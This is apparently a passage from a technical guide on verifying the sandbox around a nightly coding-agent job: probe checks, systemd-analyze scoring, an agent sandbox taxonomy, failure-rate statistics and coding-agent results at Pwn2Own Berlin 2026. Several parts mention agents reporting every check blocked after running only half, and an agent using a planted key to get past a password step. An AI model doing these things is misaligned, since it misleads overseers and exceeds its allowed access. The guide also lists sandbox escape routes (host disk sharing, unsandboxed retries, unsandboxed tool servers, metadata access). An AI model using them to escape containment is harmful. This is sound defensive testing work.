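- **A fake login key** at `/home/sandbox-test/fake-key`, on both the host and the guest, readable by every user and with different random text in each copy. If the job prints the guest's text, the file limits inside the VM have failed. If it prints the host's text, the VM is sharing the host's disk, as Claude Cowork's did.
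- **A directory** at `/srv/deps-agent/probe`, outside the workspace, that the job's account owns.
- **A domain** that the team controls, with logs from its web server and name server.

The key must not work anywhere, because the output goes to the logs and the model provider. The team can later search the logs and the pull request for the key's text, which might reveal a leak the script missed.

### Identity and privileges

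Linux lists a process's identity and privileges in `/proc/self/status`, where `self` means whichever process reads the file. For a job account with user and group number 1500, the script should print these values:

| Field | Expected value | What another value means |
|---|---|---|
| `Uid` and `Gid` | `1500`, four times each | A 0 means root's identity or group, or possibly a way back to it |
| `Groups` | Empty, or only `1500` | The account has extra access, for example to Docker |
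| `CapInh`, `CapPrm`, `CapEff`, `CapBnd`, `CapAmb` | All zeros | The process has capabilities or may be able to gain some |
| `NoNewPrivs` | `1` | `sudo` and similar programs may work |
| `Seccomp` | `2` | 0 means there is no system-call filter |

The capability fields are hexadecimal numbers in which capability number *n* adds 2^*n*. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is number 21, so a process with only that capability shows `0000000000200000`.

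In a container with its own user namespace, the script may print user 0 for a process that is user 100000 on the host. `/proc/self/uid_map` shows how the user IDs map. `CapBnd` may also be non-zero there, because the kernel gives each new user namespace a full bounding set.

`Seccomp: 2` shows that a filter exists, but a filter that allows every system call gives the same value. So the script also has to try a call that the filter should refuse.

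### Files, system calls and the network

| Attempt | Expected result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in `/srv/deps-agent/probe` | "Read-only file system" | The job can create one in the workspace |
| Read the fake key | "Permission denied" or "No such file" | The same account can read it from an ordinary shell |
| Ask the kernel to set up io_uring, with an empty argument | "Operation not permitted" | Outside the service, the error is "Bad address" |
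| Connect to the team's test host through the proxy | The proxy refuses and logs the attempt | The package registry answers |
| Connect directly to the test host's numeric address | No connection, and nothing in the host's log | The team's server can connect |
| Look up a random name under the team's domain | No answer, and no query in the name server's log | The same lookup from the server appears in the log |
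| Request `169.254.169.254`, the usual cloud metadata address, directly and through the proxy | No direct connection, and a refusal from the proxy | On a cloud server, the same request from the host gets a reply |

The lookup uses a random name because a nearby resolver may have cached the answer for an ordinary one. The name server's log shows whether a query left the sandbox, even if no answer came back.

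The sandbox fails this test if the job gets any reply from the metadata service, even an "unauthorised" error. That error means the job reached the service and only lacked the right request.

If the proxy ends a run after five refused connections, running the script from several places will reach that limit. The administrator should raise it for these checks, then restore it and test the automatic stop separately.

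### Where and when to run the checks

Running the script from a login shell tests the wrong process, because the shell may have different groups, environment variables and system-call filters from a job that systemd starts. The same mistake is easy to make inside a harness. Anthropic warns that commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so to test the sandbox, the user has to ask Claude to run them.

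The script should run from each of these places:

- **`run-job` itself**, to test what the service and the VM enforce.
- **A shell command that the agent runs**, because the harness may add limits or remove them.
- **A child process**, such as a dummy test that the project's test runner starts, in case a background service creates it without the job's limits.
- **Every hook and tool server**, and in Claude Code also the language servers and the helper command that fetches an API key, since the command sandbox covers none of them.

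To test a tool server, the team can temporarily replace its program with the script, keeping the same account and start-up settings. The agent should also try to open the fake key with the harness's built-in file tool.

The checks need to run again after any update to the harness, the kernel or the VM image, because an update can change what the same settings do. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project setting that allowed unsandboxed retries overrode a user setting that forbade them. Updates can also close gaps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code ignores a repository's `excludedCommands` if managed settings turn off the retry, as the nightly job's do. The team can confirm this by adding an `excludedCommands` entry to a test repository.

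### A misleading pass

Suppose the script prints this:

```
write outside workspace   BLOCKED
read fake key             BLOCKED
unlisted host             BLOCKED
name lookup               BLOCKED
metadata address          BLOCKED
```

If the test script counts every error as a block, a job with no sandbox could produce the same output as a sandboxed one. The script might try to write to `/usr`, where ordinary permissions already stop the account, or try to read a fake key that somebody has deleted. If the VM image doesn't include `curl`, the connection test fails with "command not found", and the DNS lookup could fail because the resolver is down. On a server outside the cloud, a request to the metadata address would probably fail because nothing is there.

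The script should therefore print the exact error and run the comparison beside each check. The team should also run the script once with the sandbox turned off, in a disposable VM with nothing private on it. Every line should then change to `ALLOWED`, and any line that doesn't change isn't testing the sandbox.

The team should read the script's own output rather than the agent's summary, because an agent can report that everything was blocked after running only half the checks.

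### The systemd-analyze score

Systemd includes a quick check of a service file:

```
systemd-analyze security deps-agent.service
```

`systemd-analyze security` gives the service an exposure score from 0.0 to 10.0, and lower scores mean tighter settings. According to Arch Linux's *systemd-analyze* manual page, the command assigns each missing protection a number based on its importance and combines them. In the manual's example, access to the host's network counts for 0.5, running as root counts for 0.4, and the service's overall score is 4.1. The team has to name the nightly service, because without a name the command lists only long-running services.

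The score covers about 80 settings, including the user, `NoNewPrivileges=`, individual capabilities, groups of system calls and access to devices. It doesn't include any protection that the service's own program applies, such as bubblewrap or a VM, so a harness in a good microVM could score badly. According to the manual, a service can also undo some protections if it lacks others, and the score accounts for only some of these combinations.

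A sandbox can get a good (low) score from `systemd-analyze security` and still have a serious hole. The score ignores `BindPaths=`, so using that setting to give the job access to Docker's socket shouldn't change it. Memory and time limits don't count either. Tightening settings to lower the score can also break the job. For instance, `MemoryDenyWriteExecute=` stops programs from generating machine code as they run, which Node.js normally does.

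The score is most useful for catching accidental changes. SUSE's *Securing systemd* recommends running the command after each update to a service file. With `--offline=true` and `--image=`, the command can examine the guest's service file before the VM starts. The `--threshold=` option makes it fail if the score is above a chosen limit, given in tenths, so 40 means 4.0. The default limit is 100, the maximum score, so no service fails unless the limit is lowered.

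### Scoring the job with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

A developer who writes as georgebuilds published a broader scoring system in March 2026. The original announcement is georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, and the scores are in a GitHub repository called `the-agent-sandbox-taxonomy`. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- **0:** nothing enforces a limit.
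- **1:** the process can get around the limit, for example by ignoring a proxy setting.
- **2:** a separate program enforces it, and the operator can change the rules.
- **3:** the kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the run.
- **4:** hardware separates the process from the resource, or the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second number, from 0 to 3, describes how detailed the control is. An on/off switch scores 1, a list of permitted items scores 2, and rules that examine each request score 3. The nightly job's design could score as follows:

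| Layer | Protection in the nightly job | Strength | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | MicroVM | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Resource limits | Fixed VM memory and a control group on the host | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Files | Separate disk with no host folders | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Network | Only a proxy that reads full requests | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Keys stay outside the VM | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Actions | The publishing program accepts only version changes | 2 | 3 |
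| 7. Records | Connection log and printed output, kept outside the VM | 1 | 1 |

These scores would count as preliminary under the taxonomy because they come from the design, not from tests. The network score is debatable. A VM without a network card qualifies for a 4, but this one can still send data out through the proxy, which enforces its rules in software. A 2 is fairer, and the full text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, recommends the lower score when in doubt.

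These scores also determine whether a sandbox counts as addressing each of the taxonomy's seven threats. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if layers 3, 4 and 5 all have a strength of at least 2. By these rules, the nightly job's sandbox fully addresses six threats and partly addresses the seventh, malicious packages, because layer 7 scores only 1. If `deps-proxy` saved the full model conversations, including the agent's tool calls, layer 7 could rise to 2. All seven threats would then count as addressed, even though the records would only help investigate a malicious package, not stop it.

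Combining products can also make the scores too generous. The taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer, which assumes that both products protect the same processes. But a command sandbox with a strong network score doesn't protect a tool server that runs outside it. Scores may also describe a product's best settings instead of its defaults. The taxonomy's rules cap a sandbox at 1 if it has an escape hatch. Claude Code gets a 3 for isolation, even though it can retry commands outside the sandbox unless the operator turns that off.

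The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, praises the taxonomy but points out that it has no layer for responding when containment fails, such as an emergency stop or replacing stolen keys. It also doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. He adds that most of the 26 product scores came from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

The program `ast-probe` can test a sandbox from the inside. It may misidentify some VMs as ordinary machines, it can't detect logs kept outside the sandbox, and it can't assess credential protection if it finds no credentials. Its results are a useful addition to the team's own script, but they don't replace it.

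### What 60 clean runs show

Some failures, including some in the agent's own behaviour, happen only occasionally, so one test can miss them. The team could put a fake key within the agent's reach, repeatedly give it an update that needs a password, and count how often it uses the key.

Suppose the agent leaves the key alone in 60 independent runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

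(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The bound is therefore about 5%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs, which gives 3/60 = 5%. A failure rate of 4.9%, which these runs don't rule out, would mean about 18 failures in a year of nightly runs. The team would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The runs also have to be independent. Reading a forbidden file 60 times with the same settings amounts to one test, because the kernel will return the same result each time. Sixty runs on the same package update aren't much better. The team should vary the updates, the errors and the location of the key.

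The calculation doesn't put an upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who adapts. It holds only if future runs resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Suppose one file name in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the sandbox. A test with 60 random names would miss it 99.4% of the time. Someone who finds that name by reading the source code can use it every night, and the sandbox will fail each time.

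### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys details of unknown software flaws and reports them to the vendors. The Berlin contest of 14–16 May 2026 included, for the first time, a category for coding agents. Its contestants were adaptive attackers with months to prepare.

The Zero Day Initiative's contest rules required each entry to start from something an attacker could control, such as a web page or a repository, during ordinary use of the agent. The entry had to run code and act outside the product's sandbox and permission limits. The products ran on Windows or macOS with default settings and no unsafe modes. Persuading the model to say something forbidden didn't count, and neither did attacks through tool servers that didn't come with the product. Each contestant had three ten-minute attempts. The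 top prizes were $40,000 each for Claude Code and Codex and $30,000 for Cursor.

The results in the table are counted from the daily posts in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). A collision is a successful attack that used a flaw the vendor already knew about or an earlier contestant had used.

| Product | Entries | Worked with a new flaw | Collision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
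| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven entries worked, and they earned $205,000 in total. People tend to enter only when they already have an attack that works, so this doesn't measure how often the products fail. Claude Code's three collisions aren't very reassuring, because a flaw the vendor knows about can still harm users until they have the fix.

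The results are weaker evidence about Claude Code's sandbox than about its permission system. Its command sandbox is off by default, and the rules specified default settings, so contestants may not have had to defeat it. None of the coding-agent entries tested the Linux sandboxes that the nightly job uses.

Other categories bear on the choice of outer sandbox. According to the three daily posts, four entries used kernel flaws to gain higher privileges on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which supports giving the job a separate kernel. But Childs reported that on the last day, a contestant broke out of VMware ESXi and ran code in another virtual machine. The results list no attempts against Firecracker, despite a $100,000 prize. Firecracker may be hard to attack, or researchers may just have preferred other targets.

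Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) reported that contestants hacked Codex again on 6 October at Pwn2Own Ireland, this time using a single argument injection flaw. Such a flaw lets an attacker add extra options to an otherwise harmless command. The results of both contests support the decision to run the whole harness inside the VM.

### No shared benchmark

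A team choosing between a stronger sandbox and stricter permissions has little evidence to compare them. In a survey of 39 papers published in July 2026, Rashidi found that researchers test isolation and access-control methods against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark. Each study uses its own tasks and attacks, so one system's 0% attack success rate may reflect easier attacks rather than a better defence.

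Rashidi also found that no isolation paper had retested its defence with the kind of automated search for bypasses that broke most command denylists. All the enforcement methods rely on rules written without mistakes, but the easiest escapes in SandboxEscapeBench came from configuration mistakes.

Some newer work covers part of the gap. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five isolation products on the same server, but no other kinds of defence. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework with 55 measures. It is an Internet-Draft, an early proposal for an internet standards body, and it expires in January 2027 unless somebody renews it. The measures make comparisons possible, but somebody still has to test the different defences against the same attacks.

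Until then, the team can do its own small comparison by running the same 20 past updates in a restricted systemd service and in a microVM, with the same checks and fake keys in both. Counting the failed checks, completed updates and minutes per run would show whether the microVM is worth its extra maintenance for this job.
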